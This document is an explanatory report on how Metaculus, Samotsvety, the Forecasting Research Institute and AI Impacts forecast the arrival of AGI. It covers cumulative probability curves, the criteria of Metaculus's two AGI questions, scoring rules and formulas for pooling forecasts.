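# How Metaculus, Samotsvety and expert panels forecast when AGI will arrive

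## What a forecast of an AGI date consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of what human minds can do. Some of the best-known estimates of when it will arrive come from Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone; Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record; the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts; and AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. All four ask people for probabilities and combine the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also covers other methods, including prediction markets and models that project from trends in processing power and hardware investment. A forecaster may well consult such a model before choosing a probability.

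A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a set of probabilities spread over many dates. The public usually sees a single year, which is easy to mistake for the forecast.

### One forecaster's curve

Suppose someone asks Nora, a forecaster, when AGI will arrive, and they have agreed on a test for whether it has arrived. She answers with a probability for each of several dates.

| By the end of | Nora's probability that AGI has arrived |
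|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

A line through these points is Nora's cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each date. The curve can never fall, because if AGI has arrived by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035. Her median date is 2035, when the curve reaches 50%. Her quartile range runs from 2030, when the curve reaches 25%, to 2050, when it reaches 75%, so she gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives between those dates. The curve reaches 90% in 2100, and the remaining 10% is the probability that AGI arrives later or never.

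A median of 2035 is compatible with a 15% chance by 2028 because the median fixes only one point on the curve. Nora puts half of her probability before the end of 2035, with 15 percentage points in the years to 2028, 10 across 2029 and 2030, and 25 in the five years after that. This leaves only about 5% for 2035 itself. Another forecaster, Omar, might have the same median but give 2% by 2028, 25% by 2033 and 75% by 2038. A newspaper would print "2035" for both. A government deciding what to have ready by 2028 faces a risk of roughly one in seven if Nora is right and one in fifty if Omar is.

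Real forecasts have this shape too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the researchers' combined curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

Why a median and not an average? Part of Nora's last 10% belongs to "never", which has no date, so nobody can compute her average date. The median exists as long as the curve gets to 50%. (If she gave "never" a 60% chance, she would have no median date either.)

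The probability left over at the end matters most when a publisher keeps it out of the headline. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The institute then asked them to assume this would happen and give the year. The median answer was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement before 2100. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 puts them on a curve like Nora's, with about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the curve climbs evenly, it reaches 50% in the later 2050s, several years after the reported median of 2050. This estimate is rough because the 80%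 and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may not come from the same expert.

A survey can ask people for points on a probability curve in two ways, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing (by what year is there a 50% chance?) and the fixed-years framing (what is the chance by 2050?). Either way, the respondent supplies a few points, and whoever runs the survey has to fit a curve through them. On Metaculus, the forecaster draws the whole distribution with sliders, and the site displays its median and quartiles. If the question has an open upper bound, the forecaster can also put some probability beyond the last date on the scale.

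### Why anyone pools forecasts

One person's curve reflects that person's mistakes, but averaging many people's forecasts can cancel out much of the error. Suppose 25 forecasters each miss the true date by about ten years, some early and some late, and their errors are unrelated. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters, so the average of 25 misses by about two years, and the average of 100 by about one.

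Now suppose that all 25 forecasters also tend to guess five years too late, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same influential report. Averaging doesn't remove this shared bias, so the group's date will be about five years late whether there are 25 forecasters or 25,000. Metaculus includes the same condition when it argues for crowd forecasts, saying that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

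The proviso matters a lot for AGI, because the forecasters may share a bias. They follow the same benchmark results and AI company announcements, and they can look up each other's forecasts. AGI has never arrived before, so there is no past outcome that could reveal a shared bias. A large number of forecasters is good evidence that the random part of the error is small, but it is no evidence about the size of the shared part.

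Pooled forecasts do well on questions whose outcomes are known. Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its public aggregate, the Community Prediction, scored in the 99.5th percentile of the 2023 ACX prediction tournament and the 97.7th percentile a year later. Its *Scores FAQ* attributes this kind of performance to an aggregate being less noisy and less biased than most of the forecasters in it, and updating more often. Pooling reduces only the biases that differ from one forecaster to the next.

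Pooling also hides disagreement. When eleven members of Samotsvety estimated in 2022 the chance of AGI within 20 years, their answers ranged from 10% to 70%, and the published aggregate was 32%. A wide pooled curve can come from people who are each unsure, or from people who are each fairly sure but disagree about the date, and the curve alone doesn't show which. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and found that, across all the questions, the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each made up roughly half of the total variation.

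### Who produces the forecasts

Metaculus started in November 2015. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists Metaculus's founders as the astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright. Anyone can sign up and forecast on any open question. Users stake no money, though some tournaments pay cash prizes to the most accurate forecasters.

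Samotsvety is closer to a club. It began as a team of three on a forecasting tournament site called Foretell, later INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists the team's relative score for the 2021 season as -3.259 and the runner-up's as -0.889, where lower is better. The founders then invited others, mostly people with strong records on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. Some joined through social connections, and Samotsvety acknowledges that this tilts the membership towards effective altruism. Worry about advanced AI is common in that movement, so this is one possible source of shared bias in the group's forecasts.

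The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the political scientist Philip Tetlock, builds panels of experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about long-term problems, according to *About FRI*. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project. Every month, the institute gives new questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the questions in those tournaments had short horizons.

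AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. In its *FAQ* on the method, the researcher in charge says that she has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth round, says that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The analysis uses answers from 1,580 researchers, whose forecasting skill is unknown.

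A forecasting platform differs from both a poll and a prediction market, though press reports often treat all three as the same thing. A poll that asks how worried people are about the environment measures their feelings, so no later event can show that an answer was wrong. Metaculus writes questions that later events can resolve, and each user builds up a record of how accurate their forecasts were. AI Impacts' survey falls between a poll and a forecasting platform. Its question about AGI has a right answer, but AI Impacts publishes the responses anonymously, so respondents don't build up a public record.

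On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. People read the price as a probability, so a share that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Traders with more money can push the price further. Metaculus instead asks each user for a probability and counts only their latest answer, regardless of their wealth or confidence. Metaculus users also don't have to tie up money for decades to forecast a question about the 2050s, as traders might.

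### Calibration and scoring rules

A single outcome is a poor measure of a forecaster's accuracy. If Nora gives an event a 15% chance and it happens, she may have been wrong or just unlucky. Her accuracy becomes clearer over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule addresses this by scoring each forecast on its stated probability and the outcome, so that confident forecasts score better than cautious ones when they are right and worse when they are wrong.

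The scoring rule affects the probabilities people report. The obvious rule is to award forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so someone who said 80% and was right scores 0.8. Metaculus shows the problem with this rule by asking whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17%. The table gives the average score for three possible answers under the obvious rule and under the logarithmic rule on which Metaculus bases its scores. Higher is better in both.

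| Stated chance of a six | Average score, obvious rule | Average score, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | -0.54 |
| 17% (the true chance) | 0.72 | -0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | -0.51 |

Under the obvious rule, the forecaster scores better by saying 5%, which she knows to be false, while under the logarithmic rule she does best by giving her honest answer. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Without a proper rule, forecasters choose their numbers partly to raise their scores, so nobody can read the pooled result as what the forecasters believe.

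Honest, knowledgeable forecasters score better on average, but not necessarily on any single question. The notes *Proper Scoring Rules* include an exercise in which the reader explains why a forecaster with the right probability will outscore one with the wrong probability *in the long run*. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so the scores behind a forecaster's reputation come almost entirely from other questions.

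### AGI and transformative AI

AGI is defined by what a machine can do, whereas transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Either can arrive without the other. A system might match people at nearly every mental task but have little effect for years because it is too expensive or is legally barred from hospitals and courts. Narrower systems might remake an economy if they were used widely enough, while still failing at things most people find easy.

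The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about both. Its AGI question is about how well AI can do non-physical jobs, with a limit on cost. It measures impact on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans, the top level. Together, these give a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, compared with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 worked out above. The comparison is loose because the impact figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. But it suggests that a fair number of these experts expect AI to cause an upheaval without meeting the institute's test for AGI.

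The labels are not used consistently. In 2022, Samotsvety answered a question about "AGI" for the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, which defined the term by the depth of the economic or other transformation that AI brings about. This report calls that TAI. Samotsvety gave this "AGI" a 73% chance by 2100 and gave 81% on a separate question that used the name TAI. Only the second question excluded worlds in which a catastrophe comes first, which may explain part of the gap.

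AI Impacts asks one group of researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another when the same will hold for every *occupation*. Both questions are about capability, because AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines "could be built". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well. Even though both questions are about capability, Portfolio reports that the median date in the latest round was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

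## What Metaculus counts as AGI

Journalists who quote a Metaculus date for AGI usually take it from one of two questions, which have very different tests. In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for "weakly general AI" and June 2033 for "general AI". About 1,700 people had forecast on the first question and 1,800 on the second, so most of the gap of more than five years probably comes from the questions' wording.

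The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), posted by "Anthony" (presumably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre). The harder one, Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 18, 2020 | August 23, 2020 |
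| Closes | January 1, 2200 | December 24, 2199 |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% on average on the MMLU exam and, in the older wording, at least 75% in every subject |
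| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on a full SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | 90% on the interview-level problems of the APPS programming test, at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

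In a Turing test, a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. The test is adversarial if the judge actively tries to expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind, last held in 2019. Its silver medal was for the first program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in typed conversation, and no program ever won it.

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense with ambiguous pronouns. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. A robust version, such as the larger Winogrande set, makes it harder to guess the answer from word associations. A mathematics score of 600 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, reached the 75th percentile in 2016. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and dodges traps, and points come so rarely that a program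 learning by trial and error gets little feedback.

The harder question uses two benchmarks from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and APPS is a set of programming problems. For each APPS problem, the system submits one program and gets credit only if the program passes every check. The Ferrari is a model kit of the kind that hobbyists build at home.

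The easier question describes its tests as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". That description is generous, because one test requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three quarters of the students who take the exam don't reach. The harder question requires only that some humans can do each task.

### The "unified system" clause

Both questions require "a single unified software system". A system is unified if it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress while it plays the game. This requirement rules out a bundle of specialised programs "cobbled together" to pass the tests one by one.

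The video game Montezuma's Revenge shows why the clause matters. According to NVIDIA, Go-Explore, an algorithm by Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Jeff Clune and others, beat the human world record and the scores of earlier learning programs at the game. But it can't hold a conversation or sit an exam. Without the clause, a developer could attach Go-Explore to a chatbot and claim to have passed two of the four tests.

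The wording dates from 2020, before chatbots routinely wrote and ran their own code. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot that trains a separate program to play the game counts as one system or two.

### How the wording has changed

Metaculus has edited both questions since they opened. An early version of the easier one was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". Even then, its author conceded that its tests set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about human-machine parity.

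The early version also required that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, so that it couldn't pass by memorising old papers. Only some later quotations of the criteria include this limit, so it is unclear whether it still applies. If it does, it may be the hardest part of the SAT requirement to verify, because AI companies rarely disclose what they trained on. A model trained on much of the public web has very likely seen ten or more SAT papers.

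Metaculus has made the harder question's criteria easier to meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, has the older wording. It requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average. By March 15, 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* captured the page, only the 90% average remained. MMLU's virology questions are notorious for faulty answers. Metaculus may have dropped the 75% minimum because a system with perfect knowledge would fail if the answer key were wrong for more than a quarter of the questions in a single subject.

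A forecast from before such an edit and one from after it are about slightly different events, though they appear on the same chart.

### Was only the Atari game left?

By early 2026, some observers thought the easier question was close to being resolved. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported on February 14 that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, argued that AI had already met three of the question's four tests. He made the case again in March, saying that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, its GPT-3 the Winograd test and its GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). He also pointed out that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out.

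Mollick's list includes three different models, but the question requires a single one. This probably matters little, because newer models can usually do what earlier ones did. Some of the claims are stronger than others.

The SAT claim is the best supported. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 600 that the question gives as a guide. The cap on SAT papers in the training data is the only serious doubt. (Blockchain.News describes the threshold as about 75% accuracy, but the criterion is the 75th percentile of human students.)

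Mollick seems to have picked the wrong model for the Winograd test. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper. It came close to 90% only on the original, smaller Winograd set, but the criterion calls for a robust version. Models have improved so much since then that this test is unlikely to be the reason the question is still open.

The claim is weakest on the Turing test. The best-known evidence for GPT-4.5 is an experiment with five-minute conversations, in which judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Each judge was choosing between the model and a real person, so they picked the real person only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4.5 was evidently good at seeming human, but these judges also can't have known much about how to expose a chatbot.

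Metaculus's administrators have said that using ordinary members of the public as judges isn't enough. They interpret the silver standard as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", because judges in past Loebner contests put Winograd questions to the chatbots. On that reading, a five-minute chat with members of the public doesn't qualify, however well the model does.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the Turing test the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. An informed judge can keep trying different lines of attack until one exposes the machine, whereas an exam has the same questions for everyone who takes it.

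Commercial chatbots also have habits that can give them away to a judge, however intelligent they are. For example, they decline in a recognisable style when asked how to make a chemical weapon. A company could probably train a version that hides such habits, but even if that would be easy, the version doesn't count under the criteria until someone builds it and enters it in a test.

Before GPT-4.5 appeared, forecasters were divided about whether the silver standard would be met. In December 2024, Metaculus's question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was closed and awaiting resolution. 791 forecasters had taken part, and the Community Prediction was 60%.

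Mollick counted the remaining requirement, the game, as unmet. Recent models can play games that nobody designed for them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, play through all of Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The model used 3,336 tool calls, at a nominal cost of $571.18.

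Astra's run wouldn't have met the Atari criterion, even on the right game. The model received data on the character's position as well as screenshots, but the criterion allows only "visual inputs and standard controls". The game was also paused while Astra was thinking. That might be acceptable, since the limit is the *equivalent* of 100 hours of real-time play, which could mean time inside the game. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark. Still, it suggests that 24 rooms of a game from 1984 won't remain out of reach for long if a developer decides to try.

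Mollick was probably right about two tests, though the evidence comes from newer models than the ones he named, and wrong about the Turing test as Metaculus interprets it. The question was still open in the summer of 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean forecasters had failed to notice what AI could do.

### The harder question's tests

There is less evidence on the harder question. OpenAI reported an average above 90% on MMLU for its o1 model in 2024, which would meet the current wording. Some forecasters were less sure that this settled the matter. Metaculus has a separate question about the same exam, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020). In July 2025, its median forecast was July 28 of that year, with a 25% chance of a date after September 5, 2026.

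Developers now advertise their models with newer programming tests than APPS, so a model might be able to score 90% on APPS without anyone publishing the result. Robotics companies don't compete at building Ferrari kits, so it is difficult to say how close they are to doing it. A single demonstration of a robot assembling the kit, or something sufficiently similar, would satisfy the criterion.

One demonstration would also be enough for the Turing test, provided Metaculus's administrators judge the test well designed. But a two-hour conversation that includes images and audio files is much harder than a five-minute chat, both for the machine and for the organisers.

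### What it takes to pass four tests at once

Suppose each of the four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2030. The chance that all four will be passed by then could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how the tests are related. If any system that can pass one test can pass them all, it is 80%. If the tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the others, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If no two tests would ever both remain unpassed, it is 20%, because the four separate 20% chances of failure add up to 80%.

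The correct figure for both questions is probably between 41% and 80%. A better language model is likely to be better at both exams and programming, but a robot that can handle small parts depends on hardware and other kinds of training, so it may arrive at a different time.

The effect on the median date can be very large. Suppose Nora's curve from the previous section, which reaches 50% in 2035, 75% in 2050 and 90% in 2100, now describes each of the four tests separately. If all four are certain to be passed at the same time, her median for the whole set is still 2035. If the tests are independent, each needs a probability of 84% before the set reaches 50%, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Nora's curve doesn't reach 84% until about 2080, so if she used her median for a single test as her forecast for the whole question, she would be about 45 years too early.

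One slow test can determine the forecast date, because the chance of passing all four tests by a given year can't be higher than the chance of passing the least likely one. If systems have already passed three tests and the fourth has a 50% chance of being passed by 2040, the median is 2040, regardless of how much AI has improved at other tasks.

Metaculus has separate questions about some parts of its AGI definition, which roughly indicate where forecasters see obstacles. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) tests only conversation. It opened on July 19, 2022 and closes on January 1, 2100. Its criteria define "long", "informed" and "adversarial" separately, and its author proposed it as a clearer definition of AGI than an older one. Samotsvety (2023) also based its AGI definition on a Metaculus question about an adversarial Turing test. *When will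 AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a time limit of 30 minutes instead of 100 hours.

| Metaculus question | Date of the figure | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes | November 2025 | 62 | April 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | October 2025 | about 1,700 | October 2027 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | October 2025 | 175 | May 2029 |
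| General AI | October 2025 | about 1,800 | June 2033 |

Forecasters expected a program that could learn the Atari game in half an hour to arrive about a year and a half before weakly general AI. This gap is easier to explain if they expected the Turing test, rather than the game, to be the last requirement met, though the 30-minute question may not require a unified system.

Metaculus forecasters expect general AI four years after the long Turing test. The general AI question already includes a two-hour adversarial conversation, so its later date has to come mostly from its other tests, and the model car looks like the slowest of them. Different people answered each question, and the groups of 62 and 175 forecasters may not think like the group of 1,800. Still, the best-known Metaculus date for AGI may depend in good part on when forecasters expect robots to be able to assemble a model car.

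### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, using its resolution criteria. The easier AGI question can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, or if the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. These rules were unchanged when Our World in Data (2023) republished the question in March.

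The harder question adds a third route, in which a committee with the same membership can resolve it by majority vote without a demonstration or a statement from the developers.

Claims made in September 2026 tested the developers' route, which may sound easy to abuse. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

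Neither Brockman's nor Huang's remark meets the Metaculus rule, which requires a system's developers to say that it can satisfy *these criteria*. For the easier question, the criteria are the Loebner test, the Winograd set, the SAT and the game. Brockman stated a belief about AGI in general rather than about these criteria, and Huang's company didn't develop the model.

Under both sets of rules, a question resolves to the day on which the successful system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judgment comes later. Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 and nobody runs the Turing test on it until 2028. If it passes, the answer is 2026. But if the organisers test only the newest model, released in 2028, and it passes, the answer is 2028, and nobody will know whether the older one could have passed. A delay in testing can therefore make the answer later even if AI is no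 less capable.

Metaculus closes some questions without an answer. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when what happened is unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and as "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't settle the answer. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

The Loebner Prize has already produced one such failure. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on September 24, 2021 and had five forecasters when Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on October 27. The contest had stopped running by then. Metaculus introduced annulment only in 2023 and might well annul the question today, since there was little doubt about the facts. The weakly general AI question avoids this problem because it requires a test of the Loebner *type*, which somebody else could hold, though people then have to argue about what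 counts as that type.

Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group who decides the outcome, for questions that look likely to cause such arguments. On the AGI questions, the question's author and two experts do much the same job, except that the author picks the experts.

Forecasters can't enter a probability that a question will end without an answer. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Metaculus will annul the general AI question still has to spread 100% of her probability over dates. Her forecast then applies only if the question works as intended.

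### Whether these are the right tests

Critics of the two questions object that we wouldn't learn much about the economy from an AI passing the tests. Every task on either list is fairly short. An AI might pass an exam, hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car, yet be unable to run a project for three months, as many office jobs require. The question would then resolve while most people kept their jobs.

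AI could also transform the economy before either question resolves. An AI that did all of the world's office work would not resolve the harder question if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the model Ferrari. Even the easier question could stay open if every company trained its chatbots to admit that they are machines. Readers relying on the Metaculus date for a warning would then get it after the upheaval had begun.

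We also don't know how many forecasters answer the question as written. Some may skip the criteria, such as the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge, and forecast their own idea of AGI, in which case the Community Prediction mixes forecasts of different events. Mollick's puzzle, that the expected date moved later as systems passed the tests, could arise because forecasters read the Loebner condition strictly, or because they never read the criteria and had raised their own standard for AGI. We can't tell from the median which explanation is right.

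Defenders reply that a forecast has to be about something people can check. The person who wrote the easier question said that AGI is hard to define precisely and that he wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks. A vaguer question would be closer to what people care about, but forecasts on it couldn't be scored if people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that even people who define AGI as matching humans at most tasks can disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

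The reply is convincing against vague wording, and the claims of September 2026 are a good example of the problem it is meant to prevent. But tests that look precise can also be disputed. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A question that required "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have resolved or stayed open depending on the set-up, which its author might never have thought to specify.

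A question about economic impact can be precise if it sets a threshold for employment or output and specifies the official statistic that will settle it. But employment can also fall in a recession that has nothing to do with AI, so crossing the threshold wouldn't show that AI was the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute instead lets its panel decide whether its jobs-based test has been met. That question can be scored, but the forecasters have to predict what a group of experts will come to believe.

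## Rules for combining several probabilities into one

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 and another gives 50%. The ordinary average is 25.5%, but another common formula for combining forecasts gives about 9%. A reader who sees only the combined figure can't tell how much it depends on the forecasters and how much on the formula.

### The formulas

A pooling rule is a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. Some rules work with probabilities and others with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, or o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 1% means odds of 1/99, and 50% means odds of 1.

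| Pooling rule | Formula | Result for 1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 25.5% |
| Median | the middle value, or the mean of the middle two | 25.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o / (1 + o) | 9.1% |
| Arithmetic mean, weighted by past performance | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, weighted by past performance | o = o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ, then p = o / (1 + o) | 4.5% |
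| Extremised geometric mean of odds | raise the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1, then convert | 3.1% |

The two weighted rows assume that the forecaster who said 1% has the better record and gets twice the other's weight. The last row uses d = 1.5. Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50%; the reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence.

Forecasts of 1% and 50% correspond to odds of 1/99 and 1. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of their product, about 0.1005, which converts to a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or 9.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves doesn't work, because it gives 7% for AGI arriving by 2030 and 70% for AGI not arriving by then, which add up to only 77%.

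The rules differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. If one forecaster says 50% and the other moves from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, from 25.5% to 25.0%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 9% to 1%. The median may not change at all. With a third forecaster at 20%, it is 20% whether the lowest forecast is 1% or 0.01%. For forecasts between about 10% and 90%, the two means are usually close, with a gap of 3 percentage points or less in simulated groups of ten.

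### What each rule assumes about the evidence

No formula can be right for every group, because the same probabilities can come from different evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a case that amounts to two people who each see a different coin toss and are asked whether the two coins landed differently. Each says 50%, and every rule in the table also gives 50%, but if the two people shared what they saw, they would know the answer for certain.

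In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when some common rules are exactly right. The arithmetic mean is right if the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. In one of their examples, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both cities are equally likely to be the one meant, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

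Two AGI forecasters can be in a similar position. If one assumes that current methods will be enough and the other assumes that they won't, at most one of them is right, so it makes sense to average their probabilities, weighted by how likely each assumption is. The geometric mean of odds can be dangerous here. If one engineer says that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a trillion, the geometric mean gives about one in a million, but few people would cross the bridge without knowing which engineer was right.

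The geometric mean of odds is exactly right if all the forecasters have the same evidence and interpret it correctly, but then they all give the same number, so the arithmetic mean is right too. The geometric mean is also right for two forecasters with separate evidence if both are overconfident and report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

When well-calibrated forecasters have separate evidence, neither mean is extreme enough. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then learns something different that raises her probability to 80%, or odds of 4. Both means give 80%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16, or 94%. Extremising the pooled odds with d = 2 gives the same answer. If both forecasters had learned the same thing, 80% would be right, and any extremising would count the same evidence more than once. The correct d for two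 forecasters is therefore 1 if their evidence overlaps completely and 2 if it doesn't overlap at all.

These calculations assume a starting point of 50%. If two forecasters start at 10% and separate evidence raises each of them to 20%, the correct combined probability is 36%, using Tammet and colleagues' adjustment for the starting point. It is higher than 20% because both pieces of evidence raise the probability. Extremising away from 50% with d = 2 would lower the pooled figure from 20% to 6%.

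This is a serious problem for AGI forecasts, because nobody knows what starting point the forecasters share, or whether they share one. They also read much of the same news, which weakens the case for extremising.

Taking the median requires no particular assumption about the forecasters' evidence. It limits the influence of a few careless or malicious answers on the pooled figure, but also that of a few people who know something the others don't. Weighting by past performance assumes that forecasters who did well on earlier questions have better evidence or judgment on this one.

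### Updating and merging

The two means also give consistent answers in different situations. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Both then see a result nine times as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. Each multiplies her odds by nine, so the forecasts become 50% and 90%.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
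| Arithmetic mean | 30%, then 79% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25%, then 75% | 75% |

The geometric mean of odds gives 75% whether the publisher pools the forecasts before or after the news. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because from the outside the group behaves like one person who updates correctly on evidence. With the arithmetic mean, the answer depends on the order.

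Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the news is also evidence about the forecasters. Suppose the result had a 90% chance of appearing if AGI is coming by 2040 and a 10% chance if it isn't. The first forecaster's original forecast then implied an 18% chance of seeing the result, and the second's implied 50%. If the publisher now weights the two forecasters in the ratio 18 to 50, the arithmetic mean of their new forecasts is 79%, the same as if it had pooled their original forecasts and then updated on the result. So the arithmetic mean is consistent too, provided that the weights change along with the forecasts.

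The arithmetic mean works better when a publisher merges several outcomes into one. The two forecasters in this table agree that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 but disagree about when it would arrive.

| Arrival of AGI | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| 2031–2040 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 22% |
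| After 2040 or never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

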